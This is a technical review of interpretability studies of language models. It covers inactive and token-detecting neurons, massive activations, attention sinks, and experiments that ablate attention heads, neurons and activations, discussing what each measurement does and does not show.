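The best-known count of inactive neurons is in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), which covers Meta's OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for any negative input, so counting inactive neurons doesn't require choosing a threshold.

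To look for dead neurons, they ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including encyclopedia articles, legal texts, mathematics problems and computer code. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of the neurons never fired. Larger models had more dead neurons than smaller ones, and their other neurons fired less often.

The 70% figure applies only to some layers in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues found hardly any dead neurons in the second half. Even if 70% of the neurons were dead in every layer of the first half, the share for the whole model would be only 35%.

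Their explanation is that early layers deal mostly with shallow patterns, such as particular words. There are few enough of these for a large model to have separate neurons for many of them, and some neurons may be left over. Later layers represent a much larger range of meanings, so each neuron has to help represent many of them.

A neuron that doesn't fire in a sample of 20 million tokens may still have a function. If it fires on an average of one token in 6.7 million, it has about a 5% chance of never firing in a random sample of 20 million. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, the same neuron would fire about 15,000 times, which could be enough for training to give it a function. The real rate could be higher if the sample leaves out the relevant kind of text. Voita and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

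Many of the living neurons in the early layers respond to particular tokens. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its neurons (64 layers of 36,864 each).

One token detector responds to "weather" with or without a capital letter. It raises the scores of likely next words, such as "patterns" and "conditions", and lowers the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors lower the scores of their own tokens in this way. This fits the definition of task computation better than that of infrastructure, because each detector does it only for its own few words. It still resembles housekeeping, since the residual stream starts with the current token and has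 to end with a prediction of the next one.

Positional neurons are a clearer case of infrastructure because they respond to a token's position in the sequence, largely regardless of its content. Voita and colleagues found them by measuring the mutual information between position and whether a neuron is on, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. Some of these neurons switch on and off at the same positions in encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code.

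In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter OPT model, ten positional neurons divide up all 2,048 positions, and none is redundant. They make up about 0.3% of the layer's 3,072 neurons. Larger OPT models rely less on explicit position markers. Many newer models, including Llama, encode position inside the attention heads instead, so counts from OPT may not apply to them.

### When "off" is a matter of degree

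In most current models, a neuron's output may be tiny, but it is almost never exactly zero. A SwiGLU neuron applies the nonlinear function x / (1 + exp(−x)) to its gate number x, which gives about −0.27 at x = −1 and −0.03 at x = −5. The test used to find dead neurons in OPT would therefore find practically none in a Llama or Qwen model.

Researchers therefore have to choose a cut-off below which activity doesn't matter. One way to justify a cut-off is to set all weaker activations to zero and check how much the model's loss rises. This goes beyond observation, and it measures how many neurons the model can do without on one token, whereas the OPT study measured how many it never uses.

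In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed weak activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9%.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that this percentage leaves out a shared expert that runs on every token. The researchers at Goodfire, the interpretability company that ran the experiment, had left that expert untouched. When it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same procedure. If all active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% to stay within the same rise in loss.

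inneratom-ai also applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Within each of four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number.

| Model family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
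| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, so more than three quarters of the largest model's neurons are nearly dispensable on a typical token. The 2.9% rise in loss is still measurable. For a model with a loss of 2, it amounts to 0.058 and lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6%.

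These results don't show that the other three quarters of the neurons are infrastructure, or even that they stay idle over a whole text. If each token used a random fifth of the neurons, about 99% of them would be used at least once within 20 tokens. Real selections aren't random, but we would expect a network full of specialized neurons to use a low share of them per token.

### A few enormous numbers

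Massive activations are far rarer than sink heads or quiet neurons. Sun, Chen and colleagues count an entry in the residual stream as massive if its size is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B they found at most four per layer, whatever the length of the text. A 4,096-token sequence has about 16.8 million entries at each layer, so at most about one entry in four million is massive.

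| Model | Largest entry | Median size | Positions in the vector | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 1415 and 2533 | First token; first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 2100 and 4743 | First token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 2070 and 3398 | First token; punctuation; words such as "and" and "of" |

The massive entries also vary little across inputs, which fits their role as a stored bias. Across 100 sequences, the standard deviation of the largest entry was about 1% of its average in LLaMA2-13B and about 6% in LLaMA2-7B. For ordinary entries, the standard deviation was larger than the average.

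Massive activations also differ from outlier features, which are positions in the vector where moderately large values appear on many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of them at a position with massive activations.

In several models the massive activations appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B they arise at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30, and in LLaMA2-13B they arise at layer 4. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) locates the jump in Qwen3-4B in the MLP of layer 7. The normalization step before that MLP makes the first token's vector larger than the others, and the MLP amplifies it much further. Sinks appear in the next layer.

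Shi and colleagues report that models of different sizes and families have a single layer of this kind. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues found more variety. The largest activations grew in several steps at intermediate layers in Falcon-2-11B, and they spiked at the last layer in Gemma-7B.

Owen and colleagues found massive activations in 17 of the 18 models they tested with a start token, all except OLMo-2-7B. They applied the cut-off of 1,000 times the median strictly, so a model whose largest activation was 900 times the median would count as having none. Some activations in Gemma 3 exceed about 65,500, the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold, so using that format can make the model's calculations fail.

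The number of massive activations doesn't measure how much of a network is infrastructure, because massive activations are values in the residual stream, while heads and neurons are parts with their own parameters. A few neurons in one early layer may create a value that heads in dozens of later layers rely on. Counting only those neurons would make the infrastructure look negligible, but counting every head that uses the value would include most of the attention heads.

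### What jobs neurons have

How often a neuron fires doesn't show what it does. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are easier to understand than researchers had believed. A gated neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

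The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds most strongly to the ship Titanic and more weakly to steam engines and other voyages, which could count as one job or several. Cammarata therefore presents the percentage as a rough guide, and notes that it also depends on how weak an activation one includes.

Tigges and colleagues traced which parts of a model drive a neuron and which parts use its output. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had only one role or had one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

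Looking only at what makes a neuron fire can be misleading. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. The two seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the output "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

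Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, started from a task instead, asking which neurons Llama-3.1-8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". About 200 neurons, or about 0.04% of the total, were enough to reproduce the model's preference between singular and plural almost perfectly.

However, Arora and colleagues set the other 99.96% of neurons to their mean activations instead of zero, so a neuron that holds a default value would have kept supplying it during the test without being counted among the 200. The small circuit therefore shows how few neurons carry the information specific to this task, but not how many others the task relies on.

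The main figures from these four studies don't separate infrastructure from task computation. A neuron that marks positions 100 to 200 and one that recognises the Titanic would both count towards Cammarata's 90%, because each has one clear job, but only the first is infrastructure. Researchers could trace circuits for hundreds of unrelated tasks and look for neurons that recur in nearly all of them, but they would need a test that can detect constant contributions.

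### Neurons that are active on every task

A simpler approach is to check whether the same neurons are highly active on different tasks. In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) did this to fit language models onto small devices by loading only some of their neurons. They ran Llama3.2-3B on 100 prompts each for question answering, summarization and translation. For each task, they summed each neuron's absolute activation over all tokens and selected the 40% of neurons with the highest totals in each layer.

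For any two tasks, 68–72% of these neurons overlapped, and for all three about 60% did. The paper gives no formula for the overlap, but it is well above chance on either of two common measures. The plainest reading is the share of one task's top neurons that are also among the other's. On that measure, two random sets that each contain 40% of the neurons would overlap by 40%, and three would overlap by 16%. On the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared neurons by the number in either set, two random sets would overlap by 0.16 / 0.64, or 25%.

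On the plain reading, 24% of the neurons in a layer (60% of the top 40%) are among the most active on all three tasks, compared with the 6.4% expected by chance. Kabakibo and colleagues call these neurons model-specific and suggest that they do general-purpose work.

The neurons in this quarter are candidates for infrastructure, but many of them are probably something else. All three tasks involve reading or writing English, so neurons for common English words and grammar would be active on each. The ranking also ignores the length of a neuron's output vector, and a neuron with a large activation but a short output vector adds little to the residual stream.

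The evidence for a separate group of task-specific neurons is weaker. Kabakibo and colleagues split each task's prompts into ten groups of ten and compared the top neurons across groups. The overlap within a task was between 58.6% and 69.5%, no higher than the overlap between tasks. Small groups give noisier rankings, which may have lowered the overlap within tasks, but the comparison doesn't show that the top neurons are specific to a task.

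They also report an overlap between tasks of only 24–26%, apparently from much the same calculation that gave 68–72%. Switching from a plain share to a Jaccard index can't explain the gap, because a 70% share corresponds to a Jaccard index of 54%. If 24–26% is a Jaccard index, it is what random sets would give. If it is a plain share, it is below chance, which would mean that different tasks tend to use different neurons. Without an exact definition, the figure is hard to use as evidence for either conclusion.

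### Why activity is not effect

A neuron's activity gives some indication of how much it matters, but its value as a guide can vary greatly between models of similar size. Kabakibo and colleagues loaded 70% of a model's neurons, chosen either by activity or at random, and used an existing method to select among them as the model ran. On a reading test, Llama3.2-3B scored 11.6 with the neurons chosen by activity and 0.3 with the random ones. Qwen2.5-3B's scores were much closer, at 35.7 and 29.7.

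The link is even weaker for massive activations. Setting them to zero ruins some models and barely affects others, although they meet the same definition in both cases.

Sink scores have the same limitation. Suppose two heads each give the first token 90% of their attention. One may put the remaining 10% on words whose value vectors cancel out, while the other uses it to carry a name to the end of the sentence, where the prediction depends on it. Their sink scores are identical, so researchers have to switch each head off separately to find out which one the model needs.

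## Ablation: switching attention heads off

Researchers first switched off attention heads systematically in 2019, mostly in translation models. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed one head at a time in an English-to-French model. Its encoder, the half that reads the English sentence, has 96 heads in six layers of 16. Only 8 of the 96 heads changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when removed, and removing four of those improved it.

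Although 92% of the encoder's heads looked dispensable one at a time, they could not all be removed together. When Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, starting with those that seemed to matter least, quality fell sharply after about 20%. In BERT, an early language model, the limit was about 40%. The 92% and the 20% aren't strictly comparable, because the 20% also covers the heads that carry information from the English half of the model to the French half, and removing those did much more damage.

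Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed many more heads by letting the model adapt. They multiplied each encoder head's output by a learned gate, added a penalty for every open gate, and continued training. In an English-to-Russian model, this removed 38 of 48 encoder heads and lowered BLEU, a 100-point score for similarity to human translations, by only 0.15 points. Because the remaining heads could adjust, the result shows how few heads an encoder can work with, but not how many were idle originally.

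The last heads to be switched off had recognizable functions, such as linking a verb to its object or attending to the neighbouring word. Attending to the neighbouring word is routing, so some of this model's infrastructure was among the hardest parts to remove.

### How many heads a model can lose on one question

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, measured how many heads a modern language model can do without on a given input. They tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Their main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. They compared six signs that a head might be inactive:

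- It gives the first token a lot of attention, averaged over the prompt.
- It concentrates its attention on a few tokens.
- The first token's value vector is short.
- Value vectors are short on average.
- The head's output is short at the last token, where the model gives its answer.
- The head's output is short on average.

Each sign gave two scores, one raw and one divided by the average for the head's layer, for 12 in total. The division helps because typical sizes change with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1 may be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last.

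The researchers computed the scores as the model processed each question and set the output of every head whose score was beyond a cut-off to zero, so the zeroed heads could differ between questions. For each score, they tried several cut-offs and reported the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's.

| Model | Heads zeroed, chosen by first-token attention | Heads zeroed, chosen by the best other score |
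|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B-DPO (fine-tuned) | 2.1% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The share ranged from 5.8% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 20.6% in the fine-tuned OLMo-2. First-token attention was the best guide in only three models. The average share was higher on two other multiple-choice tests, at 14.5% for WinoGrande, which is about pronouns, and 21.4% for PIQA, which is about everyday physics.

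The 12.2% average is slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best of 11 scores for each model using the same questions they report results on. For three of the models, they also report results for one fixed score, average output length relative to the layer. The average with that score is 8.6%, compared with 9.1% with the best score for each model, so the selection seems to add little.

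Comparisons between individual models are less reliable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried only seven cut-offs per score, each removing about five percentage points more heads than the last, so a small change in accuracy can shift a result by five points. Fine-tuning appears to more than double the share in OLMo-2 but cut it by a third in Llama-3.1-8B. However, the researchers found that fine-tuning hardly changed the heads' scores, so real changes that large are unlikely.

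### Why output size is a better guide than attention

A head's output depends on its attention weights and on the value vectors they multiply. Suppose one head gives 95% of its attention to the first token, whose value vector is zero, and the other 5% to a word whose value vector has length 10, so its output has length 0.5. A second head gives no attention to the first token and spreads it all over commas and full stops whose value vectors have length 0.1, so its output can't be longer than 0.1. The first head looks more idle on an attention map, but it adds at least five times as much to the residual stream.

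In Llama-3.1-8B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each cut-off to flag about 10% of the heads. Fewer than 19% of the heads flagged by their value vectors or outputs were also flagged for first-token attention, where chance alone would give about 10%.

Looking only at the first token also misses sinks elsewhere. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token, and OLMo-2 models use two sinks, one of them later in the text. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU, the researchers had to lower the cut-off for first-token attention to 7.7%. At the 30% cut-off that Gu and colleagues used, fewer than 15% of this model's heads would count as having a sink on these prompts, which are about 3,000 tokens long.

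The attention cut-off also had to change with the test, from 7.7% on MMLU to 26.5% on PIQA. On MMLU it flagged mostly later layers, including over 60% of the heads in layer 23, while on PIQA it flagged many early heads, including over half of those in layer 3. The cut-off for relative output length stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 on all three tests, and the share of heads it flagged in each layer was similar from test to test.

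Under those cut-offs, a head could count as "inactive" on MMLU even if its output vector was up to 46% as long as the average for its layer. Such heads contribute less than their neighbours, and the model can answer exam questions without them, but many of them still produce some output.

The share of heads that can be switched off is still far smaller than the share that have sinks. On short texts, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink by Gu and colleagues' definition. In Llama-3.1-8B, a later version, the exam score held up with at most 17% of heads switched off at a time. Prompt length explains part of the difference, but most heads with a sink evidently still do something the model needs.

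### Inactive on one question, needed on the next

The 12% figure is an average over questions, and the inactive heads can differ from one question to the next. Suppose 12 of a model's 100 heads are inactive on any given question. If they are always the same 12, engineers could delete them. If inactivity is spread evenly across all the heads, each head is active on 88% of the questions and none is safe to delete. If the 12 were random for each question, only about one head in 70 would be inactive on both of any two questions.

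Real models probably lie between these extremes. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, each layer's share of inactive heads was similar across the three tests. This suggests some stability, but it doesn't show whether the same heads were inactive each time. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fed the model three web texts a little at a time, the inactive share fluctuated at first and settled as the texts grew longer. They conclude that inactivity depends on the context. The reported share is an average over questions, so at any given cut-off, the share of heads that are inactive on every question can't be larger and is probably smaller.

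The Llama 2 7B head that is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code moves between the groups depending on the text. Guo and colleagues chose it as their example because the condition that makes it active is easy to describe. They report many other heads with subtler conditions.

Anyone who tested the head only on Wikipedia would conclude that it was idle, and a mixed sample might not reveal much of its effect. If zeroing the head raised the loss on code by 0.1, and code made up 5% of the sample, the average loss would rise by only 0.005.

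The test also limits what we can conclude from the 12%. It covered only the answer the model favoured at the end of each prompt, so it would have missed any damage to predictions elsewhere. It didn't include longer written answers, where wrongly zeroing one head could disrupt all the text that follows. The method also doesn't currently save any computation, because a head's output must be computed before it can be measured.

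### Removing sink heads for good

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, used first-token attention to choose heads for permanent removal. They first zeroed heads one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Zeroing heads with high sink scores hardly changed MMLU accuracy, while zeroing other heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered it. The pattern was most consistent in later layers. Some early layers in Llama-3.1-8B also had high sink scores, but removing heads there occasionally lowered accuracy.

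They then ranked the heads outside the first and last layers by sink score and removed the highest-scoring ones, without retraining or adjusting the rest of the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results depend heavily on which measure of damage is used.

| Heads removed from Llama-3.1-8B | Average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
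| None | 0.673 | 0.653 | 7.71 |
| 12.5% | 0.669 | 0.634 | 11.25 |
| 25% | 0.631 | 0.524 | 20.55 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. At a perplexity of 7.71, the model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of 1/7.71, or about 13%. At 20.55, that probability is about 5%. The loss rose 48%, from 2.04 to 3.02, whereas the studies of weak neurons allowed a rise of only 2.9%. By that standard, removing a quarter of the heads badly damaged the model, even though its average accuracy fell by only four points.

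Part of the gap arises because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests, about 0.34 on average across these eight tests. The intact model scores only 0.33 above that, and the pruned model lost about an eighth of this lead. On MMLU, where guessing scores 0.25, it lost about a third of the lead.

A multiple-choice test also ignores how confident the model is. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and each of three wrong answers about 13%. If ablation lowers the first to 31% and raises the others to 23%, the model still picks the right answer, but its loss on that answer rises by about 0.66. Sok and colleagues conclude that perplexity on a single body of text is a limited guide to what a model can do. The results also suggest that multiple-choice accuracy can hide the loss of heads that ordinary prediction depends on.

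The removed heads may have been contributing in at least two ways. They may have been part-time heads, dormant on most tokens and useful on a few, like the one that responds to code. Perplexity is measured on all of those few tokens, while an exam includes only its own kind of text. Alternatively, the heads may have added a nearly constant vector that later layers had adapted to. Mean-ablation would help distinguish these explanations because it keeps such a constant in place, but Sok and colleagues zeroed the heads and deliberately did not correct for their missing average output.

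The results differ again on tasks that require a written answer. The next table shows what happened when Sok and colleagues removed 12.5% of the heads. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve.

| Model | Multiple-choice average | Perplexity | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.648 to 0.641 | 10.21 to 11.27 | 0.392 to 0.263 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.673 to 0.669 | 7.71 to 11.25 | 0.491 to 0.445 |
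| Qwen3-4B | 0.649 to 0.643 | 17.31 to 19.87 | 0.861 to 0.317 |

All three models kept their multiple-choice scores almost intact, but Qwen3-4B lost nearly two thirds of its accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. Perplexity didn't predict this loss either. It rose by 46% in Llama-3.1-8B, which lost the least accuracy on GSM8K, and by only 15% in Qwen3-4B.

Small errors can add up over a written solution. If ablation added a 1% risk of a fatal mistake at each of 100 tokens, only 37% of previously correct solutions would stay correct, which would lower Qwen3-4B's score from 0.861 to about 0.315. That is close to the measured score, although nobody has shown that the errors arose this way. The same model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell less, from 0.750 to 0.543.

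These results are compatible with the finding that first-token attention is a poor guide to inactive heads, because it can be a better guide than weight size and still be worse than output size. Sok and colleagues compared first-token attention mainly with methods that rank heads by the size of their weights, in one case multiplied by the size of their inputs, and not with methods that use output size. They also didn't test OLMo-2, where first-token attention works worst.

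Whether sink-based removal outperforms weight-based methods depends on the measure. With 25% of heads removed from Llama-3.1-8B, the method that combines weights and inputs gave a perplexity of 10.75, about half that of sink-based removal, but its average accuracy was lower (0.572 against 0.631). Anyone claiming that a quarter of the heads are dispensable therefore needs to specify what the model must still be able to do.

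### Changing what the sink supplies

Switching off a whole head removes both its default and anything it does on other tokens. To isolate the default, Fesser and colleagues left the heads in place and changed only the sink's value vector or the attention it received. They did this in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and measured how much the patches' vectors changed in the final layer.

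They had first sorted the sinks in DINOv2-G, a large vision model, by the length of their values and the pattern of the resulting updates. No-op sinks had values less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones and appeared mainly in early and middle layers. Broadcast sinks had values of normal length and were mainly in deeper layers. The results of the interventions differed by type.

| Change | No-op sink | Broadcast sink |
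|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Use the head's average sink value, or a sink value from another image | Little effect | Much less effect than an ordinary value |
| Use an ordinary patch's value | Disruptive | Disruptive |
| Block attention to the sink | Disruptive | Disruptive |

The no-op results match the toy damping task, where the sink was harmless only because its value was close to zero. The rest of the network therefore depends on the head having a harmless position to attend to, even when the head adds nothing.

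This means that deleting a no-op head can do little harm even when removing its default would disrupt it. Deleting the head also removes the need for a default, but if only the default is removed, the head adds something where it used to add nothing. Finding that a model can lose 12% of its heads therefore doesn't show that it is safe to remove the start token those heads rely on.

The broadcast sinks fit the pattern for a constant contribution, in which zero-ablation does much more harm than mean-ablation. If Sok and colleagues removed some sink heads of this kind, that would explain part of the rise in perplexity. The evidence from vision models doesn't settle whether they did, because language models may divide no-ops and broadcasts differently between layers. In the language models that Sok and colleagues tested, the deeper sink heads were the safest to remove one at a time.

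### When other parts make up for a missing head

Ablation measures how a network performs without a head, which can differ from what the head contributes when it is present. The backup heads in the Mary-and-John task are an example of this in one small circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation between whole attention layers in language models recalling facts. Ablating one attention layer caused another to change its output and make up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so it isn't simply a result of training a network to cope with missing parts.

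McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of whichever token is currently most likely. This could produce compensation too, because if an ablation reduces that token's score, the late layers may lower it less. The final score would then fall by less than the ablated layer's own contribution. Most ablations affected only a few of the later layers, so the compensation doesn't seem to involve the whole network.

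Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied how language models compensate when a single attention head is removed. They found that the compensation restores only part of the head's effect and varies between prompts. Some of it comes from the final normalization layer and needs no backup components.

Suppose the correct token leads the runner-up by 5 points, 1 from one head and 4 from everything else. If removing the head makes the final vector 5% shorter, the normalization layer divides by a number that is 5% smaller, and the other parts' 4 points become 4 / 0.95, or about 4.2. The lead therefore falls by about 0.8 instead of 1, so about a fifth of the head's contribution seems unnecessary. The normalization layer does the same for any head and any task, so it is a piece of infrastructure that hides part of the effect of removing the head.

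Self-repair can therefore make a redundant head look idle. Comparing the damage from ablation with the head's direct contribution to the final scores helps to tell the two apart, because a truly idle head contributes nothing directly and removing it does no damage. Selecting heads by output size, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did, also helps somewhat, because a head with a very small output leaves little for other parts to replace. However, their cut-off also admitted heads with fairly large outputs.

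### Heads that matter only as a group

Ablating one head at a time can also miss a job that many heads share. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that if the effect of removing one head depends on whether another is present, importance is a property of the combination, not of either head alone. Testing every combination is impractical. Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three, so researchers need a way to guess which heads work together.

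Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, makes this guess from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. One head can pass information to a later one if it writes to the residual stream in directions that the later head reads. With W for the first head's write matrix and R for the later head's read matrix, the strength of the connection is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1. If the directions were random, C² would average 1/768 in GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 entries.

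Each pair of heads in different layers has three possible connections, because the later head can use the earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values. That gives 28,512 candidates among GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, and Wang kept the 1,051 that were unusually strong for their type and distance. A standard algorithm for finding clusters in networks divided the connected heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

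To test the community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The model can't predict random tokens from its weights, so its loss can drop in the second half only if it copies from the first. Wang then replaced the outputs of groups of heads with their averages and measured how much of this drop disappeared.

| Heads frozen in GPT-2 Small | Share of copying ability lost |
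|---|---|
| Random groups of 30 with the same number in each layer (median of five) | 1.9% |
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| The whole community of 30 | 94.7% |

Freezing the other 25 heads in the community one at a time had almost no effect, but freezing them together with the induction heads removed another third of the model's copying ability. Wang interprets this as redundancy that tests of single heads don't detect. The result also held in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Wang used mean-ablation, which leaves any constant contribution in place, so the lost ability must have depended on outputs that vary with the input.

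Freezing a random 21% of the model's heads left copying almost unchanged, while freezing a chosen group of the same size nearly eliminated it. Average figures can therefore mislead, since a model may tolerate losing a fifth of its heads only if they don't all belong to the same community.

The experiment doesn't show how the 25 heads help. They might stand in for the induction heads, or they might supply information that the induction heads use, with several heads supplying the same information. Freezing the 25 while leaving the induction heads intact would help distinguish the two. Wang ablated only this community because its function was already known, so we still don't know whether the other four communities also correspond to shared jobs.

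## Ablation: massive activations, neurons and normalization layers

Switching off a tenth of a model's attention heads may hardly change its exam scores, but setting four numbers in the residual stream to zero can destroy the model's performance. Sun, Chen and colleagues showed the latter with massive activations, the few enormous entries that work as a stored bias. They changed these entries only at the layer where they first appear, setting them to zero in one test and to their averages over 100 texts in another, and let the rest of the model run normally.

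| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to the mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The perplexities are for Wikipedia text, and the accuracies are averages over five tests on which guessing would score about 40%. Neither model did better than guessing when the massive activations were set to zero. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries made no difference, so altering the residual stream isn't enough to cause the damage. The network relies heavily on the massive activations, but only on their constant part.

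Owen and colleagues repeated the test on the 17 models in which they had found massive activations. Some of the perplexities they measured on Wikipedia text are below.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
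| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Both studies found that massive activations are constants, since replacing them with their mean had almost no effect in any model. Their results differ on whether models always need these constants. Zeroing them barely changed perplexity in Gemma-3-12B but raised it from 6.88 to 172 in the smaller Gemma-3-4B.

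Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would break. Models whose largest activations rise steeply in the first layers, stay level and then fall steeply tended to degrade more, but Gemma-7B broke down without fitting that pattern. Some models may recover because later layers rebuild the activations after the single intervention. That could explain Falcon-2-11B, where the activations grow in several steps and zeroing them raised perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28. It doesn't explain Gemma-3-4B, where the activations also keep growing through the network.

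### Neurons that set confidence

A few neurons in the last MLP layer, called entropy neurons, have a similarly indirect effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how they work. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when the model is certain and largest when all tokens are equally likely.

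Entropy neurons have unusually long output vectors but hardly change any token's score directly. Weight decay would probably have shrunk these vectors during training if the neurons did nothing useful.

Entropy neurons act through directions that have little direct effect on the model's output scores. In GPT-2 Small, the final scoring matrix turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 scores. A singular value decomposition ranks the 768 directions of the residual stream by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, and for roughly the last dozen the amplification is close to zero. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. This has almost no direct effect on the scores but makes the vector longer, so the final normalization layer divides everything by a larger number.

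Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. An entropy neuron adds a vector at right angles to the existing one and three quarters as long. By Pythagoras, the sum is 1.25 times as long as the existing vector. The scores shrink to 3.2, 1.6 and 0, and the probabilities become 80.5%, 16.2% and 3.3%. The ranking is the same, but the model is less confident.

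To measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through the normalization layer, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablate the neuron twice. The average absolute change in loss is its total effect, TE. They then repeat the ablation with the normalization layer's divisor held at its original value, which gives the direct effect, DE. The share that depends on normalization is

1 − DE / TE

If ablating a neuron changes the loss by 0.010, but by only 0.002 with the normalization divisor held fixed, then 80% of the change comes through the divisor. This share can be negative if normalization cancels part of the neuron's direct effect.

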